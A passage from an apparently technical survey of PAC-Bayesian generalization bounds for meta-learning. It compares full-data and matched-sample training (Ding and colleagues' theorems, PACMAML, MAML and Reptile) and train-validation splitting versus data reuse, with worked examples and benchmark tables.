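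The slower square-root bounds depend instead on the harmonic mean of the sample sizes. If half the tasks have 5 examples and half have 500, the harmonic mean is 9.9, while the ordinary mean is 252.5. The harmonic mean stays close to the small sample sizes because each task has equal weight in the average and the small tasks contribute most of the uncertainty. Unlike the minimum, it rises when tasks other than the smallest get more data.

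Zakerinia and Lampert avoid the problem by keeping the tasks apart inside the bound. For task $i$ alone, Maurer's result limits the mean of $e^{m_i\mathrm{kl}}$ to $2\sqrt{m_i}$. The samples are independent, so the limits multiply, and a single change of measure for all tasks gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n m_i\,\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q_i,S_i)\,\big\|\,L(Q_i,D_i)\big)\le\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|P)+\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\ln\frac1\delta+\sum_{i=1}^n\ln(2\sqrt{m_i}).$$

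The errors on the left are also averages over $P\sim\mathcal Q$. As one task's sample grows with the divergences fixed, its observed error approaches its true error at the fast rate, however small the other tasks' samples are. Pinsker's inequality turns the result back into a square-root bound with the harmonic mean. The numerical bound is the largest average true error that satisfies the inequality, which can be found by search.

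The last sum is a drawback for few-shot tasks. It adds $\ln(2\sqrt5)$, or about 1.5, for every task with five examples, and training on more tasks does not reduce this amount per task. In the five-way example, it raises the limit from 62% to 72%. Zakerinia and Lampert also prove a Catoni-type bound that lacks this sum but requires the developer to fix a parameter for each task in advance. They can impose both bounds at once, which sometimes gives a lower limit than either alone.

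Unequal sample sizes also raise the question of how to weight errors. The task-centric risk gives each task the same weight, while the sample-centric risk weights a task by its number of examples. Zakerinia and Lampert suggest the task-centric risk for a service that wants to satisfy each of its customers, and the sample-centric risk for a business that wants as few wrong predictions as possible. The sample-centric bound is simpler and depends only on the total number of examples, but the sample-centric risk can hide failures on small tasks. If half the tasks have 5 examples and half have 500, the small tasks get only about 1% of the weight. The transfer risk that few-shot researchers use is task-centric.

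Zakerinia and Lampert computed the bounds for a pretrained image network with about 5.5 million parameters. They split two datasets of small photographs into tasks of unequal size, with three classes per task for CIFAR10 and ten for CIFAR100. The table gives the bounds on the task-centric error.

| Bound from Zakerinia and Lampert | split-CIFAR10 | split-CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root bound with harmonic mean | 0.307 | 0.595 |
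| kl bound with smallest sample size | 0.347 | 0.616 |
| New kl bound | 0.272 | 0.591 |
| New kl and Catoni bounds together | 0.270 | 0.591 |

The improvement is 3.7 percentage points on split-CIFAR10 and 0.4 on split-CIFAR100. Fast-rate bounds improve most when the training error is low, and on the ten-class tasks it is too high for a large improvement. All the bounds are well below the error from guessing, which is 67% with three classes and 90% with ten. However, they apply only to fresh data from the training tasks, not to new tasks.

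For new tasks, Zakerinia and Lampert add the step from the training tasks to the environment, also in kl form. Let $B$ be the largest average true error on the training tasks that their multi-task bound permits, with the cost of choosing $\rho$ included. The limit on the transfer risk is then the largest $R$ that satisfies

$$n\,\mathrm{kl}(B\|R)\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{4\sqrt n}\delta .$$

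With 1,000 tasks, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and $B=5\%$, the limit is about 10%, compared with 14% from the square-root form. When the errors are small, the total allowance shrinks like $1/m+1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt m+1/\sqrt n$.

### Different sizes, same distribution

In the meta-learning theorem of Zakerinia and Lampert, each task can have any number of examples from 1 up to some maximum. The theorem assumes that the sizes of future tasks come from the same distribution as those of the training tasks, so its guarantee does not cover deployment where tasks typically have fewer examples than in training.

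Suppose again that half the tasks in the environment have 5 examples and half have 500, and that the theorem limits the transfer risk to 20%. Since errors can't be negative, the average error on the five-example tasks is at most 40%. In general, if a share $p$ of the tasks has five examples, the limit for those tasks is the overall limit divided by $p$. If the training environment contains no five-example tasks, the theorem gives no limit for them.

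The argument fails at the step from tasks to environment. This step averages the true errors after the base learner adapts on $m_i$ examples, and the average converges to the transfer risk of an environment with those sample sizes. If a developer has 600 photographs per class and adapts on all of them in five-way training tasks, then $m_i=3{,}000$. With an average divergence of $\ln120$ and unlimited tasks, the bound of Zakerinia and colleagues then adds only 3 percentage points to the training error. The guarantee is valid, but it applies to a learner that will get 3,000 examples in deployment. With five examples, the same formula adds 69 points. Ding and colleagues modify the PACOH bound to cover training and deployment tasks with different sample sizes.

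The experiments accompanying these theorems often have the same mismatch. Amit and Meir learned their priors from tasks with 60,000 examples each and tested them on new tasks with 2,000. Zakerinia and colleagues used 600 examples per training task and 100 per test task. In both cases the learned priors reduced the error considerably, which is evidence that a prior learned from tasks with many examples can help on tasks with fewer. However, the bounds used as training objectives did not cover those test tasks.

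## The case for matching the number of examples

Vinyals and colleagues first proposed matching training to testing as a design principle. Their largest experiment supports their method as a whole. They took the ImageNet classifier that had reached 87.6% accuracy on randomly chosen new classes, turned it into a matching network and trained it further on 5-way 1-shot episodes. Accuracy rose to 93.2%, which removed almost half of the errors. However, the architecture and training objective also changed, and the comparison didn't include a network trained with five or fifty examples per class, so the result can't show how much of the gain came from the number of examples. Ding and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for matching that number.

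### Full-data training and its penalty

The bounds in the previous section apply when deployment tasks have about as many examples as training tasks. Ding and colleagues use two environments instead. The training environment $\tilde T$ and the deployment environment $T$ produce the same kinds of task, but $\tilde T$ supplies more examples of each. Their Theorem 3 covers a base learner that adapts to training task $i$ on all $m_i$ of its examples:

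$$R(\mathcal Q,T)\le\hat R(\mathcal Q)+\Big(\frac1\lambda+\frac1{n\beta}\Big)\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\frac1{n\beta}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\mathrm{KL}(Q(S_i,P)\|P)+C+\Delta_\lambda,$$

$$\Delta_\lambda=\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal P}\,e^{\lambda\left(R(P,T)-R(P,\tilde T)\right)}.$$

Apart from $\Delta_\lambda$, this is the PACOH bound of Rothfuss and colleagues. The gain comes from $\beta$, which the developer can now set in proportion to the larger training sample size. The average divergence between the task posteriors and the prior then has a weight of order $1/m_i$ instead of $1/m$. With 100 examples per training task and 5 in deployment, the weight is one-twentieth as large, although the divergence may grow because more examples can move the posterior further from the prior.

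The exponent in $\Delta_\lambda$ compares two learners that start from the same prior $P$. One adapts on as many examples as deployment will provide, the other on as many as each training task contains, and the difference $R(P,T)-R(P,\tilde T)$ is the error that the extra examples remove. If both learners get five examples, the difference and the penalty are both zero. If the training tasks contain 100 examples each and deployment provides only five, the error will be lower in training than in deployment, and $\Delta_\lambda$ compensates for this. In slides on the paper, Ding and colleagues describe the penalty as growing steadily with the gap between the sample sizes.

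The penalty is also larger than the plain average of these differences. Suppose extra examples reduce error by 10 percentage points for 99% of the priors, weighted by the hyper-prior, and by 50 points for the remaining 1%. The average reduction is 10.4 points, but the penalty is 27 points for $\lambda=20$ and almost 50 points for $\lambda=1{,}000$, because the exponential puts more weight on the largest difference as $\lambda$ grows. Since $\lambda$ usually grows with the number of training tasks, more tasks can make the penalty larger. The formula also averages over the hyper-prior, which describes the developer's knowledge before training, so it includes uninformed priors that nobody would use after training and that benefit most from extra examples.

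A corollary in the same paper lets the developer replace $\Delta_\lambda$ with $R(\mathcal Q,T)-R(\mathcal Q,\tilde T)$ when that is smaller. This version depends on the learned hyper-posterior, but it is close to a tautology, since adding the difference to the risk in $\tilde T$ gives the risk in $T$ by definition. Ding and colleagues consider the difference impossible to estimate in practice. A developer with hundreds of examples per training task could estimate it by letting the base learner adapt on five examples from each task and testing it on the rest. But that test already measures the transfer risk, so there is no need to go through full-data training.

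### Adapting on a few examples and scoring on all of them

This measurement is the idea behind Theorem 4. For each training task, the developer draws a subset $S_i'$ from the full sample $S_i$, with as many examples as a deployment task will have. The base learner adapts on $S_i'$ only, and the developer scores the result on all of $S_i$:

$$R(\mathcal Q,T)\le\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat L\big(Q(S_i',P),S_i\big)+\Big(\frac1\lambda+\frac1{n\beta}\Big)\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\frac1{n\beta}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\mathrm{KL}(Q(S_i',P)\|P)+C.$$

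The penalty is gone, and $\beta$ can still grow with $m_i$.

Both proofs go from the observed error to the true error on the training tasks, and from there to the environment. They part at the second step. Write $\tilde R(P)$ for the average true error on the training tasks after adaptation from the prior $P$. The proof of Theorem 3 has to control the gap between this average and the transfer risk, and it splits the gap in two:

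$$R(P,T)-\tilde R(P)=\big[R(P,T)-R(P,\tilde T)\big]+\big[R(P,\tilde T)-\tilde R(P)\big].$$

The second bracket is sampling error, which averages to zero and shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The first bracket does not depend on which tasks the developer drew, so adding tasks does not reduce it. Its exponential average is $\Delta_\lambda$. In Theorem 4, the base learner gets as many examples in training as in deployment, so the expected value of the average true error on the training tasks equals the transfer risk $R(P,T)$, and the first bracket disappears.

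The step from observed to true error barely changes. A change of measure covers all posteriors at once, so it applies whether the learner computed its posterior from the whole sample or from five examples in it. In either case, the observed error is an average over all $m_i$ examples, so the extra examples still tighten the bound.

The theorem's condition is an equality of averages, $\mathbb E[m_i']=\mathbb E_T[m]$, but the proof requires the two counts to have the same distribution, as Ding and colleagues say in the text. If half of the deployment tasks have one example and half have nine, training with five every time matches the average but does not prepare the learner for either kind of task.

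In the five-way one-shot example, with unlimited tasks and the best fixed $\beta$, increasing the examples per training task from five to 3,000 again lowers the amount added to the observed error from 69 to 3 percentage points. This time, the learner will get only five examples in deployment. The observed error is also more informative, because 2,995 of the 3,000 examples were not used to adapt the predictor.

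### The computed curves

Ding and colleagues computed the bounds on the synthetic Sinusoid regression tasks. They used 20 training tasks with 5, 10, 30, 50 or 100 examples each, and fixed the deployment sample at five examples. The base learner was a Gaussian process, a regression method for which the terms of the objective have exact formulas. With five examples per training task, the two theorems give the same bound. With more, the full-data bound rises, eventually levelling off for some values of $\beta$, while the matched bound keeps falling up to 100 examples. The other plotted terms tend to fall under both strategies, so the penalty causes the rise in the full-data bound.

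The curves are evidence about the direction in which each bound moves, not about the error it guarantees, because Ding and colleagues left out the part of $C$ that comes from the spread of the losses. They held $\beta/m_i$ fixed along each curve, at 10, 30 or 100, and argue that this keeps the omitted terms constant, but those terms can be large. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma would put the within-task part at $\beta/(8m_i)$, which is 1.25 at the smallest ratio, enough to make the bound vacuous. But the squared error in this experiment has no upper limit. Ding and colleagues also gave the divergence of the hyper-posterior a weight of $1/(n\beta)$, without the $1/\lambda$ that accounts for generalizing from only 20 tasks.

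### A simpler version with separate query sets

If the query set leaves out the support examples, the argument becomes simpler and stronger. The learner computes its posterior without seeing the queries, so the average error on them is an unbiased estimate of the true error. A whole training task then counts as one observation between 0 and 1, whose expected value is the transfer risk of the prior. Maurer's single-task theorem applies directly, with priors in the place of predictors and tasks in the place of examples:

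$$R(\mathcal Q,T)\le\mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat L\big(Q(S_i',P),S_i\setminus S_i'\big)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}\delta}{2n}}.$$

The inequality no longer contains the divergence between the task posteriors and the prior. With 1,000 independent tasks, a hyper-posterior divergence of 10 and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 9 percentage points, whether deployment offers five examples or five hundred. In effect, the developer simulates deployment $n$ times and averages the results. If the simulations use a different number of examples than deployment, the inequality still holds, but it bounds the transfer risk of a different environment.

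Farid and Majumdar (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability*, derive a similar bound by a different method. They use PAC-Bayes only to generalize from old tasks to new ones, and rely on uniform stability within each task. A base learner has uniform stability $\beta_{\mathrm{US}}$ if replacing any one of its examples changes its loss on any input by at most $\beta_{\mathrm{US}}$, averaged over starting points. Gradient descent is stable if it takes few, small steps, which suits a method meant to adapt quickly.

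Their basic bound adds $\beta_{\mathrm{US}}$ to the observed error, along with a square root like the one above. In the version with validation data, the learner adapts on $m$ examples and the developer scores it on those and further ones, $m_i$ in total. The stability term shrinks to

$$\frac{m}{m_i}\,\beta_{\mathrm{US}}.$$

For a convex loss and a fixed number and size of steps, $\beta_{\mathrm{US}}$ is of order $1/m$, so the term is of order $1/m_i$. The extra data have the same effect as in Theorem 4. Farid and Majumdar include the support examples in the score because their proof requires it, but the simpler bound gives a guarantee without them and without any stability term.

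PAC-BUS, the algorithm that minimizes their bound, can also give non-vacuous guarantees on small problems. In one test, each task is to tell whether points in a disc lie inside a smaller disc whose position and size vary. In another, called Mini-Wiki, the learner assigns each sentence to one of four Wikipedia articles. The comparison includes MR-MAML, a method from *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019), whose bound also scores the adapted predictor on data it did not adapt on. The losses are cross-entropies rescaled to between 0 and 1. The bounds hold with about 99% confidence, except that the value for Amit and Meir's method is only an estimate.

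| Method | Disc, bound | Disc, test loss | Mini-Wiki 1-shot, bound | Mini-Wiki 1-shot, test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-BUS | 0.221 | 0.166 | 0.500 | 0.392 |
| MR-MAML | 0.342 | 0.158 | 0.740 | 0.392 |
| Amit and Meir | 1.054 | 0.165 | – | – |
| MAML | none | 0.170 | none | 0.392 |

The PAC-BUS bound is vacuous on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters that requires a deep network. Farid and Majumdar attribute this partly to the divergence term, which grows with the number of weights. Using separate query sets removes the divergence within tasks, but the bound still includes a term for choosing the starting point from the training tasks.

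### Two algorithms from two bounds

Ding and colleagues also use their theorems to explain MAML and Reptile, which handle a training task's data differently.

MAML comes from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It starts with network weights $\theta$ and draws a batch of tasks. For each task it takes $k$ examples per class and makes one or more gradient steps, for example

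$$\theta_i'=\theta-\eta\nabla\hat L(\theta,S_i').$$

It then draws new examples from the same task and computes the loss of the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ on them. Finally, it changes the original weights $\theta$ in the direction that most reduces the sum of these losses, and starts again with other tasks. Since $\theta_i'$ depends on $\theta$ through a gradient, this update requires second derivatives of the loss. Computing these takes time and memory, so Finn and colleagues also tried a first-order version that omits them.

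Reptile is simpler. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, start from weights $\theta$, draw a task and run several gradient steps on its data, which leads to new weights $\tilde\theta$. They then move the starting point part of the way there:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon(\tilde\theta-\theta).$$

Reptile does not use a separate query set. With a single gradient step per task, it is equivalent to ordinary training on the average loss over all tasks, but with several steps it finds a different solution. Nichol and colleagues illustrate the difference with sine waves of random height and phase. The average of all these waves is zero everywhere, so a network trained on the average loss learns to output zero. Reptile's network also outputs roughly zero at first, but it can fit a new wave from ten points after a few gradient steps.

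To connect the algorithms to the bounds, Ding and colleagues replace distributions with points. The prior is a bell curve of width $\sigma$ around a center $p_0$, the hyper-prior is a bell curve of width $\sigma_0$ around zero, and meta-training returns the single center $p_0$. The base learner returns a single set of weights $q_i$ for each task. Up to a constant, both bounds then become

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat L(q_i,S_i)+\Big(\frac1\lambda+\frac1{n\beta}\Big)\frac{\|p_0\|^2}{2\sigma_0^2}+\frac1{n\beta}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\|p_0-q_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

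Under Theorem 3, the base learner may use all of $S_i$, so it can choose the $q_i$ that minimizes its task's share of this expression, $\hat L(q_i,S_i)+\|p_0-q_i\|^2/(2\beta\sigma^2)$. Because $q_i$ is at a minimum, a small change in it has no first-order effect on that share. The gradient with respect to $p_0$ can therefore ignore the dependence of $q_i$ on $p_0$, and each task contributes $(p_0-q_i)/(\beta\sigma^2)$. A step against this gradient moves the starting point $p_0$ towards the task's solution $q_i$, as in Reptile. The hyper-prior adds a slight pull towards zero.

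Under Theorem 4, $q_i$ may depend only on $S_i'$. If the base learner takes a few gradient steps on $S_i'$ from $p_0$, the resulting $q_i$ does not minimize the loss on $S_i$, so the gradient must include how $q_i$ changes with $p_0$, which introduces second derivatives. As the width $\sigma$ goes to infinity, the distance penalty vanishes, leaving the MAML gradient. If the base learner does not adapt, so that $q_i=p_0$, the same expression gives ordinary pretraining on all tasks together.

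The derivation explains the form of the algorithms, but the guarantees do not apply to them. The divergence of a single point from a bell curve is infinite, and the constant that Ding and colleagues drop includes it. Replacing the point with a narrow bell curve makes the constant finite but still very large. A curve 100 times narrower than the prior adds about 4.1 to the divergence for every weight, or 410,000 for a network with 100,000 weights.

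The match with Reptile is also looser than the match with MAML, because actual Reptile takes a limited number of gradient steps and has no explicit distance penalty. Nichol and colleagues expanded the updates for small steps and found the same two components in both algorithms. One reduces the average loss over all tasks, and the other favours starting points from which a step on one batch of a task's examples also helps on another batch. MAML gives the second component four times as much weight relative to the first as Reptile does. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) treats Reptile as an approximation to MAML's gradient, with an error that nobody has characterized in general. That description applies when Reptile takes a few small steps and resembles MAML, whereas the derivation from Theorem 3 applies when Reptile runs to convergence on all the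 data and becomes the theorem's full-data method.

### PACMAML

Theorem 4 also leads to a new algorithm. PACOH, which follows from Theorem 3, uses the Gibbs posterior for the whole sample $S_i$. Theorem 4 rules this out because the base learner may only see $S_i'$. Ding and colleagues therefore reweight the prior by the fit to the subset, with a separate strength $\alpha$:

$$Q_i^\alpha(h)\propto P(h)\,e^{-\alpha\hat L(h,S_i')}.$$

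Inserting this posterior into the bound gives the PACMAML objective, in which each task contributes

$$-\frac1\beta\ln Z_\alpha(S_i',P)+\hat L(Q_i^\alpha,S_i)-\frac\alpha\beta\hat L(Q_i^\alpha,S_i').$$

The first term matches PACOH's, except that $Z_\alpha$ uses $\alpha$ instead of $\beta$ and the subset instead of the whole sample. The second is the error of the adapted predictors on the whole sample, and the third corrects for fit already included in the first. If the subset is the whole sample and $\alpha=\beta$, the last two terms cancel, leaving the PACOH objective.

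For most networks, nobody can compute the gradient of this objective exactly, and simple random estimates of it vary too much to be useful. Ding and colleagues use an approximation that needs only first derivatives. It runs two adaptations for each task, one on $S_i'$ and one on all of $S_i$, and uses the difference between them much as MAML uses second derivatives. So although PACMAML scores a learner that adapts on few examples, its training also draws on a solution fitted to all of each task's data. The approximation also saves memory. When Ding and colleagues adapted the layers above the sixth in BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, PACMAML needed 33 GB and MAML 120 GB.

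### From a tighter bound to a lower error

Theorems 3 and 4 bound the errors of two different training methods, and the method with the looser bound may still have the lower error. In Farid and Majumdar's disc experiment, PAC-BUS has the tightest bound, but MR-MAML and Amit and Meir's method both have lower test losses, even though the bound for Amit and Meir's method is vacuous. Similarly, Reptile did slightly better than MAML in both 1-shot and 5-shot tests on miniImageNet, although Nichol and colleagues trained it with 15 examples per class for both. The two algorithms differ in many other details, so this does not show that 15 examples are better than one, but an algorithm derived from the looser bound can evidently still perform well.

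Some methods do not minimize the bound that motivates them. In *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Huang and Michailidis (2026) study how to infer a system's dynamics from a short record of its states. Successive states depend on each other, so bounds for independent examples do not apply. Huang and Michailidis prove a bound that allows for this dependence, and they test their learner by adapting it on a short initial stretch of the record and scoring it on a later one. But they use the theory only to motivate their training objective, which they call a surrogate.

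A more specific problem for the argument is that the penalty $\Delta_\lambda$ depends on the hyper-prior and the two environments, but not on the hyper-posterior. It therefore acts as a constant in a training objective, and the algorithm picks the same prior whether the penalty is 0.01 or 10. Ding and colleagues drop the penalty from the PACOH objective for this reason. Yet when the error of the full-data methods in their regression experiment eventually rises with more training data, they attribute the rise to the penalty. The penalty cannot have made the choice of prior worse, because it does not affect that choice.

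A better explanation is that full-data training minimizes the wrong objective. With enough tasks, it finds the prior that works best for a learner with $m_i$ examples, which may not be the best prior for a learner with $m$. Suppose prior A gives an error of 30% after 5 examples and 10% after 500, while prior B gives 40% and 5%. A developer who trains with 500 examples will choose B, and the system deployed with 5 examples will err on 40% of its inputs instead of 30%. The relevant quantity is the difference $R(P,T)-R(P,\tilde T)$ for each candidate prior, which is 20 points for A and 35 for B. Ding and colleagues average this difference over the hyper-prior, which obscures the variation between priors that causes the wrong choice.

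This argument for matching doesn't depend on comparing bounds. With unlimited tasks and perfect optimization, matched training minimizes the transfer risk itself, so no other way of choosing among the same priors can do better. How much matching reduces error depends on the problem. If B also had the lower error after five examples, both methods would choose it, and matching would make no difference.

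The advantage is less certain when the number of tasks is limited. A score after adaptation on five random examples depends heavily on which five they are, so matched training compares priors using noisier measurements. Drawing several support sets from each task can reduce this noise but not remove it. Matched training removes a bias from the objective, but full-data training may have less variance. Theorems 3 and 4 don't show which matters more, because they bound each method's risk without comparing the priors that the two methods would choose.

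Under Theorem 3, the base learner adapts on all the examples and the developer scores it on the same ones. Under Theorem 4, it adapts on fewer examples and most of the scoring examples are new to it, so part of the benefit may come from scoring on new examples rather than from adapting on fewer. Nichol and colleagues found that first-order MAML performed markedly worse on Omniglot when the scoring batch overlapped with the adaptation batches, but still performed well when they were separate. Ding and colleagues likewise suspect that PACOH does poorly on images because its base learner has already overfitted the examples it is scored on. A fair test of the number of examples would compare matched training with a learner that adapts on, say, 500 examples and is then scored on 100 others.

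### The same kinds of task

Theorem 4 removes the penalty only if training and deployment tasks are of the same kind. Ding and colleagues say a major limitation of their work is that it does not allow for other shifts between training and deployment. In the proof of Theorem 3, the bracket $R(P,T)-R(P,\tilde T)$ is the difference in risk between the two environments, whatever its cause. If the deployment tasks are harder or need different features, a penalty therefore remains even when the numbers of examples match.

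In the dog experiment of Vinyals and colleagues, a matching network trained further on 5-way 1-shot episodes without dogs classified 58.8% of the dog queries correctly, one percentage point less than the classifier it started from. The same kind of training had improved accuracy by almost six points on randomly chosen classes. Vinyals and colleagues suspected that the drop occurred because the training episodes combined classes at random, while the test required the network to tell similar classes apart. They suggested drawing training episodes from groups of similar classes, which would match the difficulty of the task as well as the number of examples.

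## The case for using all the data of each training task

The main objection to matched training is that it wastes data. In a one-shot episode, the base learner adapts on only one photograph per class, even if the developer has 600. A prior built from full-data solutions should be more accurate. Similarly, an embedding network learns more from each photograph when it has to tell 64 or 80 training classes apart at once than when it sorts five at a time.

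In the matched training of Ding and colleagues, the examples not used to train the base learner still help to score it, which partly answers the case for training on all the data. Whether this makes up for training it on fewer examples depends on what the learner transfers from one task to the next.

### An illustration with a single number

The following example is artificial, but it is simple enough to calculate exactly. Each task has an unknown mean, and these means vary around zero with variance 1. Each example is the task's mean plus noise with variance 4. The learner sees $k$ examples and estimates the mean by multiplying their average by a fixed number $c$, which it learned in meta-training. Its expected squared error is

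$$(1-c)^2+\frac{4c^2}{k},$$

where the first term comes from shrinking the estimate towards zero and the second from noise. The best multiplier is $k/(k+4)$. A developer who trains with 25 examples per task, and scores on fresh ones, therefore gets $c=0.862$. In a deployment task with one example, this multiplier has an error of 2.99, which is far worse than ignoring the example altogether. Matched training gives $c=0.2$ and an error of 0.80.

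A learner could instead carry over a ratio $L$ and estimate the mean as the sum of the examples divided by $k+L$. The best $L$ is the noise variance divided by the variance of the task means, which is 4 for every $k$. A developer can therefore learn $L$ from 25 examples per task and use it on a task with one example without increasing the error.

| What the learner brings to a one-example task | Squared error |
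|---|---|
| Multiplier 0 (no adaptation) | 1.00 |
| Multiplier 0.862, from 25-example training | 2.99 |
| Multiplier 0.2, from one-example training | 0.80 |
| Ratio $L=4$, from training with any number of examples | 0.80 |
| Multiplier 1, from scoring on the adaptation examples | 4.00 |

Real base learners resemble either the multiplier or the ratio. A single gradient step of size $c$ from zero, on half the squared error, gives exactly $c$ times the sample average, so MAML with a fixed step size behaves like the multiplier. Bayesian updating behaves like the ratio. The Gibbs posterior used in PACOH behaves like the multiplier if the developer keeps $\beta$ fixed, and like the ratio if $\beta$ grows in proportion to the number of examples.

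The ratio transfers between sample sizes only if the model it is based on is correct. If the examples in a support set also share a disturbance with variance 0.5, as photographs from one afternoon share the same light, the best ratio is $4+k/2$, which depends on $k$. Training with 25 examples then gives $L=16.5$. With one example in deployment, the error is 0.90, compared with 0.82 for matched training.

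The last row of the table concerns scoring. If the developer scores the learner on the same examples it adapted on, the best multiplier is always 1, because the sample average fits its own sample best. Adding examples or tasks does not correct this.

### How precisely the tasks locate a prior

The objection is strongest when the learner must estimate the center of the tasks. Suppose the task means in the same example vary around an unknown center instead of zero, and the learner shrinks its estimates towards its guess of that center. With 25 examples from each of $n$ tasks, full-data training estimates the center by averaging all the examples, with variance $1.16/n$. Matched training that adapts on one example and scores on one other has variance $7.5/n$. With ten tasks, error in the estimated center adds 0.48 to the deployment error under matched training, compared with 0.07 under full-data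 training.

Most of that loss comes from the tiny query set. If the learner adapts on one example and the developer scores it on the other 24, the variance drops to $1.51/n$. If the developer also repeats the episode until every example has served as the support set, the matched estimate becomes identical to the full-data one, so small support sets lose no information here.

*How Important is the Train-Validation Split in Meta-Learning?* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies the same question in many dimensions. The learner carries over a center $w_0$, a list of $d$ weights, and adapts to a task by minimizing the squared error on the task's examples plus a penalty $\lambda\|w-w_0\|^2$. The paper compares two ways of using the $m_i$ examples of a training task. Splitting means adapting on some of the examples and scoring on the others, while reuse means adapting on all of them and scoring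 on the same ones.

Without assumptions about the tasks, only splitting each task's data is safe, because its expected loss equals the deployment loss of a learner that adapts on the same number of examples. Reusing the data can lead to the wrong center even with unlimited tasks. Bai and colleagues construct a one-dimensional environment in which this happens for every sample size and every $\lambda$.

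If every task is exactly linear and noise-free, however, the best center is the mean of the tasks' true weights, regardless of $\lambda$ or the number of examples. Both methods converge to this mean, so a center learned from hundreds of examples per task is also the best one for a new task with five examples.

Reuse also gets there with fewer tasks. Bai and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs, task weights that vary equally in all directions, and many more tasks than dimensions. The squared error of the learned center is then about $CR^2/n$, where $R^2$ is the average squared distance of the tasks from the center. With $\gamma=d/m_i$ and the best settings for each method,

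$$C_{\text{split}}=1+\gamma,\qquad C_{\text{reuse}}\le\max\Big\{1+\tfrac{5}{27}\gamma,\ \tfrac5{27}+\gamma\Big\}.$$

When a task has as many examples as dimensions, the constant is 2 for splitting and 1.19 for reuse, so splitting needs about 1.7 times as many tasks for the same precision. In a few-shot setting, the advantage of reuse almost disappears. Five examples in 1,000 dimensions give $\gamma=200$ and a constant of 201 for splitting. The constant for reuse cannot be below 200, since five examples provide information about only five directions, so the gain is at most half a percent.

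The best split in this model leaves no examples for adaptation, so training becomes ordinary regression on the pooled data of all tasks. This is very different from full-data training, although both use every example.

In experiments on miniImageNet with neural networks, reuse was again more accurate than splitting, at 50.8% against 48.8% on 5-way 1-shot tasks and 67.4% against 63.6% on 5-way 5-shot tasks. However, the five-shot comparison does not test whether matching the number of examples at deployment helps, because neither method adapted on five photographs per class during training. Each training task had six per class, so reuse adapted on six, which was closer to the deployment number than the three used by splitting.

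### When reuse learns the wrong representation

Saunshi, Gupta and Hu (2021) defend splitting each task's data in *A Representation Learning Perspective on the Importance of Train-Validation Splitting in Meta-Learning*. Because they attribute much of the success of few-shot systems to good representations, they study meta-training that learns a representation instead of a center. In their model, meta-training learns a matrix that transforms the inputs, and the base learner fits a linear predictor to the transformed inputs. The inputs have $d$ dimensions, but the solutions of all tasks lie in an unknown $k$-dimensional subspace (this $k$ is not the number of shots). The number of examples needed for a new task is proportional to $k$ if the subspace is known and to $d$ if it isn't.

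With reuse, the learner can reach a low training loss without finding the subspace. The labels are noisy, and a representation that keeps all $d$ directions can fit the noise in the adaptation examples better than one that keeps only $k$. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a representation that treats all directions alike can come arbitrarily close to the best possible training loss. In deployment, this representation is no better than no meta-training. It is the higher-dimensional version of the multiplier of 1 in the illustration. The theorem shows that such solutions exist, but not that training always reaches one.

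With splitting, unnecessary directions raise the loss. Suppose the base learner adapts on $m'$ examples and the representation keeps $r$ directions, including all the ones it needs. When $r<m'-1$, the noise adds

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{r}{m'-r-1}$$

to the query error, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With 25 adaptation examples, keeping 5 directions adds $0.26\sigma^2$ and keeping 20 adds $5\sigma^2$. Saunshi and colleagues show that, with unlimited tasks, the minimum lies at exactly the $k$ directions of the true subspace. The result requires moderate noise and a number of adaptation examples at least proportional to $k$.

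The theorem does not require the number of examples in training to equal the number in deployment. If the numbers match and the base learner uses the same regularization, the training loss and the deployment loss are equivalent. But the same subspace is best for almost any other number, so splitting the data matters more here than matching the numbers. In a simulation with 50 dimensions and a 5-dimensional subspace, a learner that adapted on 8 examples in training and 15 in deployment had an error of 0.40, compared with 0.38 for a learner given the true subspace and 0.69 for the best version of reuse.

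Small adaptation sets have a separate advantage in this model. With 1,000 adaptation examples, the difference in loss between keeping 5 and 20 directions shrinks from $4.7\sigma^2$ to about $0.015\sigma^2$. The true subspace still minimizes the loss, but an optimizer can easily miss such a small difference. In the theorem, the training loss must be within a small multiple of $\sigma^2/m'$ of its minimum, so the required precision increases with the number of adaptation examples. A developer may therefore want to train with small adaptation sets even if deployment will provide more examples.

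On image tasks, Saunshi and colleagues' representation learner classified 65.4% of miniImageNet 5-way 5-shot queries correctly with splitting and 33.5% with reuse. On Omniglot, making the network 32 times wider raised one-shot accuracy from 87.8% to 91.6% with splitting but lowered it from 80.6% to 67.8% with reuse. Given plenty of labelled data, a linear classifier could still separate all 413 test classes perfectly using the representation from either of the widest networks. The reuse network had kept the necessary information, but spread it over too many directions for a classifier to learn to use it from one example per class.

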